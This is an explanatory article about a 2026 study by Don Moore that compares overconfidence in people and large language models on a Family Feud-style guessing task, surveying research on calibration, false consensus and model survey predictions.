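# The 2026 Family Feud study of overconfidence in people and large language models

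## The study and what has been made public

The 2026 *Family Feud* study is a psychology experiment that compares overconfidence in people and large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both groups guessed how other people had answered survey questions, as contestants do on the American game show *Family Feud*, and then estimated how well they and others had done. The only listed author is Don Moore, a psychologist and professor at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business. In October 2026 he asked forecasters to predict by 30 November which group had been more overconfident. As of early December, no results appear to have been published.

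### The public record

Moore has made public a short entry on the Social Science Prediction Platform, titled *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*. He lists the study under the number sspp-2026-0049-v1, classes it as social psychology, gives the country as the United States and puts the length of the forecasting survey at 15 minutes. The abstract describes the task, the estimates that followed it and the measures Moore derives from those estimates, which he calls overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. It ends with the question for forecasters: "Who was more overconfident by these measures--humans or LLMs?"

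Moore wrote the abstract in the past tense, which suggests that the people and the models had already done the task when he asked forecasters to predict the results. His question could also have more than one answer, since a group could score higher on one measure and lower on another.

A 15-minute survey presumably told forecasters more than four sentences can. In the public abstract, though, Moore leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to interpret a result:

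- Which models took part, in which versions and with what instructions. A result for one model need not hold for another.
- How many people took part and how he recruited them. The equivalent for a model is the number of times it did the task, which he does not give either.
- Which survey questions he used, and how many. Their difficulty alone can push measured overconfidence up or down.
- How he scored the answers. He could have credited only the most popular answer, or given points in proportion to an answer's popularity, and a respondent's estimate of "my score" means something different in each case.
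- Whether he paid for accuracy. Money gives a person a reason to try hard and to report an honest estimate. It is not obvious what would do the same for a model.
- Who the "others" were. For a person they were probably the other participants. For a model they could have been people, different models or further runs of the same model, and any measure of overplacement depends on which.

Some of this may be in a preregistration, a dated plan that researchers file before they collect or analyse their data. Moore said in the Center for Open Science's *Q&A with Researcher Don Moore* (2025) that each of his studies ordinarily gets its own project on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The project holds the preregistration and study materials, with data and code added later. He gives no link to such a project in the October entry.

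### Three kinds of overconfidence

Suppose a student gets five questions right on a ten-question quiz. If she believes she got seven right, that is overestimation. If she believes she did better than most of her classmates, when most of them did better than she did, that is overplacement. If she is 99% sure that she got exactly seven right, when guesses like hers are correct far less often, that is overprecision, which means being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants. Each error has an opposite (underestimation, underplacement, underprecision), which gives a negative value on the same measure.

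These errors need not occur together. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which Moore co-wrote, gives the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimates her score and is overprecise about it. A researcher who asked only for her expected score would call her underconfident, while one who asked only how sure she was would call her overconfident.

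Psychologists wrote these definitions for people, and "believing" is an awkward word for what a program does. In studies of this kind, a model's belief is the estimate it outputs when a researcher asks for one.

### How a model produces an answer and a confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large body of writing, and usually adjust them afterwards using people's ratings of its answers. The model generates its answer to a survey question this way, and when a researcher asks how sure it is, it generates a figure such as "80%" in the same way. Whether that figure matches how often the model's answers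 are right depends on training, so a researcher has to check.

Repeated runs can differ because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose the question is what people take to the beach, and the model gives "towel" a 60% probability of being the next word and "sunscreen" 25%. Software that always picked the most likely word would print "towel" every time, but software that picks words in proportion to their probabilities will print "sunscreen" about a quarter of the time. An early difference like this can change the rest of the response, including the stated confidence. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but researchers cannot always adjust it. Michael and colleagues had to run OpenAI's GPT-o3, one of the models in their study, at a temperature of 1.0.

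A model's stated confidence also doesn't have to obey the rules of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports experiments that collected models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, they added up to roughly 135% to 243% when the answer being judged came from the user, and roughly 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own. The wording of a request can therefore change the stated confidence substantially even when the question stays the same, which is one reason to want Moore's exact instructions.

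### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Moore posted his question on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results before they are known or published. According to its *FAQ*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna of Berkeley and Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto lead the platform, which is free for researchers and forecasters. It opened in 2020 and now reports 76,313 predictions on 150 studies.

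Bogdanoski and Hoeberling explain the procedure in *Announcing the launch of the Social Science Prediction Platform*. A researcher writes and uploads a survey that describes the study and asks for predictions, such as the size of an effect. The researcher then chooses to survey senior specialists, doctoral students, or members of the public who have signed up. The researcher can download the forecasts on a date fixed in advance. Once the study has results, forecasters can compare their predictions with them. According to the platform's *Newsletters*, a survey typically draws about 50 responses, many of them from a standing panel of forecasters.

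The platform's team wanted independent estimates, so its forecasters work separately. In a prediction market, participants can see one another's best guesses before they make their own, which the team considers a possible source of bias.

Researchers collect forecasts mainly to guard against hindsight. In *Were those experiment results really so predictable?*, DellaVigna told Counts (2019) that a researcher will present findings that took years, and someone in the audience will object that everybody knew this already. In most such cases, DellaVigna said, that person "would have said the same thing had we found the opposite result". Forecasts recorded before the results are known show what people expected.

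Moore's question seems especially prone to this problem, because either answer would look obvious afterwards. Decades of psychological research would make it unsurprising if people were more overconfident, and many people have heard of chatbots confidently stating falsehoods, so the opposite result would be unsurprising too.

Forecasts can also make a finding of no difference more valuable. Journals seldom publish such null results because they tend not to look significant. Counts reports Vivalt's argument that a null result becomes more interesting when it differs from what people expected. If most forecasters had predicted a wide gap between Moore's two groups, a finding that they were about equally overconfident would be worth reporting.

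A researcher who knows roughly how large an effect to expect can also plan how many participants are needed to detect it. This benefit probably came too late for the October study, because its participants had already done the task.

Moore has supported the platform since before it opened. In 2019, when it was still a test site, he told Counts that one of its great strengths was that it "capitalizes on the wisdom of the crowd", and that it might help a field establish a consensus that new results could build on. He also spoke at a workshop on forecasting in the social sciences that the platform's organisers held in Berkeley in October 2023.

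### How good the forecasts are

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined all 100 projects that researchers had posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024. The projects had drawn 53,298 forecasts, and DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the projects. For these, they compared the forecast and actual treatment effects, meaning the difference an intervention makes to the people who receive it. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Roughly, forecasters were better at judging which interventions would have larger effects than at estimating the size of those effects.

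Academics' forecasts were slightly more accurate than other people's, but expertise in the field brought no improvement. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than the rest, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" whose accuracy carried over from one study to another. Forecasters who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate. This last finding is close to Moore's subject and is a reason not to give extra weight to the forecasters who sound most confident about his study.

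These regularities allow some correction. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to shrink forecasts to allow for the usual exaggeration, and how to give more weight to people with a good record. (They took their own medicine, too. In 2025 they put the analysis of the 100 projects up for prediction on the platform before they released it.)

It is less clear how far the correction applies to Moore's question. DellaVigna and Vivalt intended the platform for forecasts of "the effects of untested social programs", according to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Purpose*, and they measured how much forecasters exaggerate the effects of interventions. Moore's study, as far as the abstract shows, has no intervention and compares people with models. Forecasters might exaggerate the gap between the two in the same way, but the 100 projects do not establish that they do. In any case, the forecasts will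 be evidence only of what forecasters expect. The study's result may take some time, since DellaVigna and Vivalt had no results for 34 of the 100 projects when they wrote.

### How Moore came to the question

Moore has spent much of his career studying overconfidence, in laboratory volunteers and elsewhere. In the interview with the Center for Open Science, he mentions recent work showing excess certainty in published estimates of physical constants and in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. He turned to language models more recently, and the October study follows two earlier steps in 2026.

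The first was the paper with Michael, BenShushan and the statistician Jacob Bien, which appeared in the spring. They gave eleven models several sets of questions, from science trivia to law-school logic problems, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The models were too sure on average, and most of all on hard questions. They point out that item confidence, the probability attached to a single answer, cannot separate overprecision (being too certain of one's answers) from overestimation (putting one's chance of success too high). If a model gives 90% confidence to each of its answers and is right 70% of the time, the same 20-point gap reflects both. Item confidence also doesn't measure overplacement, because the model isn't asked about anyone else.

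Michael and colleagues also describe a solution, which is to ask for an estimate of the score on a whole test and then ask separately how certain the respondent is of that estimate. A respondent can underestimate the score and still be too certain of the estimate, as with the student who was sure that she had failed. They end their discussion by calling for research that distinguishes the forms of overconfidence in language models.

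Within weeks, Moore (2026) used a forecasting survey, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, to ask for predictions about a study that "will compare" the two groups. The survey, numbered sspp-2026-0010-v1, was dated 30 April, took five minutes and closed on 5 June. Moore described one key measure, a belief distribution, in which a respondent gives each possible outcome a probability and the probabilities add up to 100%. He intended it as a test of overprecision. The April abstract contains nothing about the other two kinds of overconfidence or about *Family Feud*.

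By October, Moore's design included all three kinds of overconfidence and a named task, which respondents had completed. This was much closer to what the spring paper had called for. The relationship between the April and October studies is uncertain. Moore gave them different numbers and project labels ("LMO" and "UFS"), and he does not say in either abstract whether they share data. They could be separate experiments, or one plan that grew over the summer. April's belief distribution is a reasonable guess at how he measured overprecision in October, but he has not publicly confirmed it.

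## The task of guessing what other people answered

The task in Moore's October study comes from *Family Feud*, a television game show that has run in the United States, with breaks, since 1976. The show's makers put an open question to 100 people and group similar replies together. Two families then compete to guess the replies. An answer earns one point for each person in the survey who gave it, as long as at least two people did.

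In the bonus round, two members of the winning family take turns answering the same five questions against the clock, and they need a combined 200 points to win the main prize. This is the part of the show most like a psychology experiment, because each player answers alone and receives a score. Moore describes his task on the Social Science Prediction Platform as "in the style of Family Feud", which doesn't specify how much of the format he kept.

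### One survey, three questions

Suppose the survey question is "Name something people often lose at home", and 100 people reply as follows (the figures are invented):

| Answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|
| Keys | 38 |
| Phone | 27 |
| Remote control | 14 |
| Glasses | 9 |
| Socks | 6 |
| Wallet | 3 |
| Three other answers, one person each | 3 |

It is easy to confuse three things that a player might be trying to work out:

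- What do people really lose most often? It could well be socks. To find out, someone would have to keep records in a large number of homes.
- What would I say? A woman who mislays her glasses every morning would say "glasses".
- What did the largest number of people say? They said "keys".

Players score in *Family Feud* only by guessing what other people said. An expert on lost property could play badly, and so could someone with unusual habits who answered every question sincerely.

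### How the scoring changes the difficulty

Suppose a player guesses "phone". If only the most popular answer counts, she scores zero. If an answer earns a point for each person who gave it, she scores 27 out of a possible 38, or 71%. Whether she is right to think she did fairly well therefore depends on the scoring rule.

The same thing happens to a player who makes no attempt to predict anybody and simply gives his own answer. If he is typical of the people surveyed, he says "keys" with a probability of 38%, "phone" with a probability of 27%, and so on down the table. When only the top answer counts, he is right 38% of the time. When answers earn points, his average score is each answer's probability multiplied by its points, all added up:

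(0.38 × 38) + (0.27 × 27) + (0.14 × 14) + (0.09 × 9) + (0.06 × 6) + (0.03 × 3) ≈ 25

That is 66% of the maximum. Crediting only the top answer makes the test much harder, and difficulty alone can change how overconfident people appear.

It also makes the score depend more on luck. Suppose 30% of the population would give one answer and 26% another. In a survey of 100 people, the less popular answer will come out ahead by chance roughly a quarter of the time. A player who knew these percentages exactly would then score zero on that question, whereas under the points rule she would usually lose only a few points.

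### Starting from one's own answer

A player has no survey to consult, but she knows what she would say herself. People rely heavily on their own responses when they estimate what others think or do. For *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse without losing their course credit. Each student decided in private and then estimated what percentage of other students would agree. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. On average, those who agreed thought that 62.2% of students would do so, while those who refused thought that only 33.0% would, so both groups believed they were in the majority.

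The name of the effect is slightly misleading. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it as overestimating how far other people share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviour. Ross and colleagues made the weaker claim that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. When they asked students to wear an "Eat at Joe's" sign, 70% agreed, and those students underestimated the share who would agree, guessing 60.8%. This still counts as false consensus, because the students who refused guessed that 43.3% would agree.

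In another of their studies, 80 students described themselves on 34 items and estimated how other students would answer. On 32 of the items, students who gave an answer thought it was more common than students who gave the other answer did. For example, students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. But for everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television, none of the differences was statistically significant.

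These students may not have been reasoning badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a person's own choice is evidence about what other people choose. Dawes (1999) points out that people can infer how common something is from a single observation, and that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect when the observation is about oneself.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out the arithmetic with an urn of 100 chips. Each chip is red or blue, and every possible mixture is equally likely. Before anyone draws a chip, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. If the first chip drawn is blue, the estimate should rise, because urns with many blue chips were more likely to produce it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate. After *n* draws, of which *k* were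 blue, it is:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One blue chip therefore gives 2/3, or 67%, and one red chip gives 1/3, or 33%. Similarly, a student who has agreed to wear the sign has a sample of one student, herself. If she knows nothing else about the other students, she should guess that 67% would agree, and a student who refused should guess 33%. The students' actual guesses averaged 62% and 33%.

So the Stanford result on its own cannot show a bias. A test for bias has to give people other evidence as well, and Krueger and Clement ran one. They described the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asked them to estimate how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then told the students about one participant, then three, and finally 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not.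 By the formula, a gap of 33 points would have been reasonable at that stage, but it should have shrunk to about 4 once the students had heard about 20 people who all agreed. Instead, both groups raised their estimates and the gap stayed about the same.

Warnings and feedback, alone or together, did not reliably reduce the bias either. In a separate experiment with 122 students and 40 statements from a personality test, Krueger and Clement told some students about the bias, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both for a third group.

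A *Family Feud* player can sensibly start from her own answer when guessing what other people said. But people tend to stay too close to their own answers even when they have good reason to guess something else, and a player with unusual tastes may not notice how poorly hers match other people's.

### Estimating how many people would say a word

Judging how popular an answer is takes a different skill from naming a popular one. Buchanan and Maxwell compared people and language models on this skill in *Do large language models Dunning-Kruger?* (The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of low performers to be especially overconfident.) For the human side, they used results they had published in 2020. Participants saw a cue and a response, such as LOST and FOUND. They were asked to imagine that 100 American college students had replied to the cue with another word, and to estimate how many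 had given that response. These estimates can be compared with word-association studies, which have recorded how often people actually give each response.

Perfect estimates, graphed against the true figures, would form a straight line that started at zero and rose by one for every extra student. People's lines started too high and rose too slowly. In an invented example, a participant might guess 35 for a response that 2 students in 100 give, and 60 for one that 75 give. She has the order right, but she greatly overestimates the rare response and underestimates the difference between the two.

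The models were BERT, which Google released in 2018, and several close relatives. BERT fills in missing words in a text and cannot hold a conversation, so Buchanan and Maxwell gave it a sentence about 100 students who heard the cue. They took the probability BERT assigned to the response word and rescaled it to be comparable with the human measures. The lines started even higher than people's and were almost flat, or sloped downwards. BERT's figures were high for nearly every pair of words and differed little between common and rare responses.

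This is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The probability of a word in a sentence is not an estimate of how many students would say it, and the height of BERT's line depends partly on the rescaling. A current model can read the question and reply with a number. Buchanan and Maxwell use "overestimation" to mean exaggerating how common a response is, while in Moore's study it means exaggerating one's own score.

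### ProtoQA, an early test on *Family Feud* questions

Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) turned the game show into a test for language models called *ProtoQA*. They collected 9,762 questions and answers that fans had transcribed from the show as training material. Because a model might have seen those questions before, they wrote new ones for the test by altering existing questions enough to change the answers. For example, a question about what people forget to put on when they leave home in a hurry became one about what people usually do before leaving for work. They put each new question to 100 people in the United States, and two experts sorted the replies into groups. For the question about leaving for work, 43 people gave answers about showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast, so a pair of players who said "grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" would score 73.

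The researchers tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with and without extra training on the show's questions. The table gives the points for the top guess as a percentage of the most that one guess could earn. The three rows differ only in how they decided whether a guess matched a group of replies.

| What counted as a match | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with extra training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
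| Identical wording | 5.6 | 29.4 | 78.4 |
| Synonyms from a dictionary database | 6.2 | 36.4 | 78.4 |
| Similar meaning, as measured with another language model | 38.7 | 55.0 | 81.2 |

People did far better in every row. The most generous marking method multiplied GPT-2's score by seven but barely changed the human score. The team checked that method by hand, found that about a quarter of its matches were wrong, and recommended the synonym method as the safest. If Moore let people and models answer in their own words, he also had to choose how to mark the answers, and a strict rule could have penalised whichever group phrased its answers less like the survey's respondents.

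To get the human score of 78.4%, Boratko and colleagues asked 30 more people each question, pooled their replies and treated the most common one as the human guess. The score therefore belongs to a small group, and a single player would probably do worse. These people answered the survey question for themselves rather than predicting other people's answers, and their pooled answers matched the first 100 people's because they came from a similar population. The researchers pooled 300 answers from GPT-2 in the same way. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "One thing people do when they wake up is", which is closer to asking what people do than what they say.

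That difference may account for some of GPT-2's mistakes. When asked to name something around the house that people often replace, respondents commonly said light bulbs. GPT-2 missed this answer even after its extra training, and Boratko and colleagues suggest that this is because people rarely write about changing light bulbs. Current models are much more capable than GPT-2, so the fact that it scored below people in 2020 is no reason to expect the same in Moore's study.

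### What models say when they answer for themselves

People may start from their own answer when they guess other people's, so it matters how closely a model's own answers resemble those of people. For the October version of *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) collected such answers from 105 models. The models received 96 short requests, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each request eight times.

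The answers were very uniform. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies across all the models. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. When Parikh asked the models to pick any English word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

People's answers are much more varied than the models'. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had records of the first example that American undergraduates gave in a study published in 2004. On average, the most popular answer in a category made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. Oak was the first tree that 31% of the students named. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of them named, but it appeared only three times in 828 replies from models.

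The models and the students also often had different favourite answers. For 14 categories, Parikh had the full range of human answers and could give each model one vote, as each student had. The two groups had the same favourite in only 5 of the 14. The models had mostly chosen a different common answer rather than a strange one, since 92% of their votes went to something that at least one student had also said.

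Parikh acknowledges that the comparison is rough. The students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word, and the two sets of answers were collected twenty years apart. Those problems might explain a few changes in the most common answer, but probably not a difference as large as 95% versus 31%.

Much of the uniformity seems to arise when developers train a model on example conversations to make it a useful assistant. Parikh tested successive stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Before this training, 23% of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models, and afterwards 54% did. Some of the increase reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. But even before the training, it usually ranked the most common answer above the other popular ones.

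Asking a model to name a tree is different from asking it which tree most people would name, so none of this measures how well a model plays *Family Feud*. In the countries category, 66% of the students named the United States, their own country, while the models named it twice in 820 replies and mostly chose places such as Japan, France and Canada. A model that replies "Japan" might still correctly predict that American students would say "the United States", but Parikh did not ask the models for that prediction.

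The census shows what would happen if a model guessed other people's answers by giving its own, as the false consensus effect suggests a person would. If each model had guessed its usual answer, the models' favourite would have matched the students' in about a third of the 14 categories. The census doesn't show whether models actually guess this way, but an experiment could settle that by asking the same model both what it would say and what most people would say.

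### How well models match real surveys

Two papers from 2026 compare newer models with real survey answers. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared the economic judgements of 15 models with 45,983 responses from a panel of leading economists to 885 propositions. The models usually took the same side as the majority of the economists. They did worse when the economists were divided, which explained their lower accuracy on recent propositions. If the same holds for everyday questions, models should do well in *Family Feud* when one answer dominates and less well when several are close. This is only a guess, because agreeing with economists is a different task from predicting what the public will say.

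A common complaint about using models as stand-ins for people is that they miss the spread of human opinion, and another is that their answers change with the wording of the question. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied both problems using 144 moral scenarios judged by a representative sample of Americans and 38 moral beliefs from a survey covering 32 countries. Simple changes to how they asked the models reduced both problems.

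The spread matters in *Family Feud* too. A player who knows only that "keys" is the favourite can make the best guess, but she has to know roughly how many people said it to predict how many points it will earn. Dillion and colleagues' result also means that a model that did poorly in Moore's study might have done better with better instructions.

### How well the task suits a comparison

The task has advantages for comparing people with models. Counting the survey replies gives an answer key. The task needs no specialist knowledge, unlike the law-school logic problems in the spring paper that Moore co-wrote. Ordinary participants have spent their lives among the people whose answers they are guessing, so a model gains less from having read more textbooks.

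A language model's training data may include the show's questions and answers. The fan websites that Boratko and colleagues used hold well over 10,000 televised questions with their answers, and the ProtoQA dataset has been public since 2020. A model trained on these could recall answers instead of predicting them, which would raise its score and could change its measured overconfidence. Writing new questions and surveying people on them would largely avoid this problem.

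Small changes in wording also affect the answers. When Parikh asked models for "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were "diamond", compared with 88% when the request was for "a precious stone". The models' favourite painter was Picasso when answers were limited to one word, and Vincent van Gogh when they were not. Rewording a question could therefore make it easier for one group without changing its difficulty for the other.

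The instructions for a model also need to specify whose answers it should guess. An American participant who reads "Name a country" will probably assume that the people surveyed were American. A model answers users all over the world, so without that information it could lose points for guessing about the wrong population.

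## Confidence in a single answer

Most research on overconfidence in language models uses item confidence, the stated probability that one particular answer is correct. The method is easy to use because it works with any question that has a known answer, and psychologists have used it on people for decades. It can show whether users should trust a model that reports 90% confidence, but it cannot distinguish between two of the three kinds of overconfidence in Moore's October study.

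### Measuring calibration

A respondent is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Researchers usually summarise the error in one number:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a negative result means underconfidence.

Suppose a player takes two ten-question quizzes. On each quiz she is 90% sure of five answers and 50% sure of the other five, so her mean confidence is 70%.

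| | Right when 90% sure | Right when 50% sure | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz A | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 50% | 20 points |
| Quiz B | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 70% | 0 |

On quiz B, she was 30 points too confident about half of her answers and 30 points too doubtful about the other half. She looks perfect only because the two errors cancelled in the average.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and average the gaps. Bins with more answers count for more:

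ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

- Quiz A: (5/10 × |80 − 90|) + (5/10 × |20 − 50|) = 20 points
- Quiz B: (5/10 × |60 − 90|) + (5/10 × |80 − 50|) = 30 points

ECE doesn't show whether the respondent was too confident or too doubtful, so researchers need both measures. It also depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten answers on quiz B went into a single bin, the ECE would fall to zero. ECE also tends to be higher for small samples. With five answers at 90% confidence, the closest possible results are four or five right, and both are 10 points off. A person who answers ten questions will therefore tend to have a worse ECE than an equally well-calibrated model that answers thousands.

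Well-calibrated confidence can still be uninformative about a single answer. A player who is 70% sure of every answer and gets seven out of ten right scores zero on both measures, but her confidence doesn't distinguish the three wrong answers from the seven right ones.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues used both measures in their spring paper. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five were marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

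The results behind this average differ widely between the sets of questions. The table gives rounded means over the 11 models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
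| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Law-school logic problems | 84% | 59% | +25 |

(With the six sets counted equally, the models averaged 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. Both figures are lower than the overall ones in the paper, but the gap is similar.)

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic problems. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues present their evidence of it in AI as new.

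Difficulty also depends on who is answering. Four of the models got at least 95% of the logic problems right. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, while stating average confidence of 64% to 90%. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and 86% confident, while GPT-o3 was right 97% of the time and 82% confident. A researcher who had tested only GPT-o3 would have concluded that models are underconfident about logic. A comparison of people with models could mislead in the same way if the questions are hard for one group and easy for the other.

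### LifeEval

Logic problems and science trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The paper's example is an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses 78 and states a 35% probability that the guess is within five years.

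The researchers can calculate the true chance from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. In the example, it is the share of men alive at 25 who die between the ages of 73 and 83. For each age in that range, the researchers multiply the probability of surviving to that age by the probability of then dying at it, and add up the results. They can compare the model's stated probability with this exact one, so luck doesn't affect the score.

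On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of only one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points but confidence rose by only 46. This insufficient response to difficulty produces the hard–easy effect.

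The reasoning models did much better than the chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation between confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence when difficulty rises by 10 points | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups guessed about equally well. Even perfect guesses would have averaged only 56.8%, because nobody can know when a stranger will die. The groups differed in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. Its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, meaning it gave nearly the same confidence however hard the question was.

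Some models may have remembered the life tables from their training data. Michael and colleagues had another model check the answers for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3, all reasoning models. But memory is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The answers from the other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed almost no strong evidence, although about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's showed weak evidence. Both models still had a lower ECE than any chat model on the answers with no evidence of memory. It is harder to say that reasoning itself was responsible, since some of the chat models were also older or much smaller.

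### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all eleven models. Research on their successors is patchy, and the results vary considerably by model and task.

In a test called *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3.1. Some questions could be answered only by luck, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected score of 0.1875.

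Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, almost level with the best models, but a single person's score doesn't show how people in general compare.

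*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the same test and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence.

The most recent models in this research had to name the author of an anonymous text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gives these results for public texts:

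| Model | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

This task was very hard, so the hard–easy effect would predict heavy overconfidence. DeepSeek's model was heavily overconfident, but Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident and GPT-6.1 Sol was overconfident by only 3 points, so the effect is evidently not inevitable in models.

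Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found large overconfidence on a harder task, solving open problems in geometric analysis. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 such problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. After they removed flawed and already solved problems, 87 remained. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of solving each one, but it solved nine (10.3%).

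Solving nine open problems is a considerable achievement, and the estimates were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. But the design made overconfidence more likely. The model chose its own problems and kept only those with high estimates, so problems it had overrated were especially likely to make the list. It also gave its estimates before starting work, whereas Moore's respondents gave theirs after finishing the task.

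### People and models on the same problems

Few researchers have given people and models the same questions. The closest precedent for Moore's study is *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), by Sun, Li and colleagues. They wanted questions whose answers a model was unlikely to have memorised, so they wrote a program that used rules of logic to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, if a person is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the program infers that the person is in Japan and turns this into a yes-or-no question.

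Five models answered 10,000 of these questions. People recruited online each answered ten, drawn from 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand. The table compares the two groups on those 2,000.

| | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| GPT-o1 | 96% | 81% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85% | 62% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
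| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 95% | 62% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 35% | 60 points |

GPT-4o and the people were right about equally often, so the gap in overconfidence comes from their stated confidence rather than the difficulty of the questions. People said their answer was a coin toss in nearly 35% of cases, while the models' average confidence was never below 85%.

When people were 100% sure, they were right only 81% of the time, and when they thought they were guessing, they were right 54% of the time. They were overconfident at the top of the scale and slightly underconfident at the bottom, so part of their good average comes from these errors cancelling out, as in quiz B.

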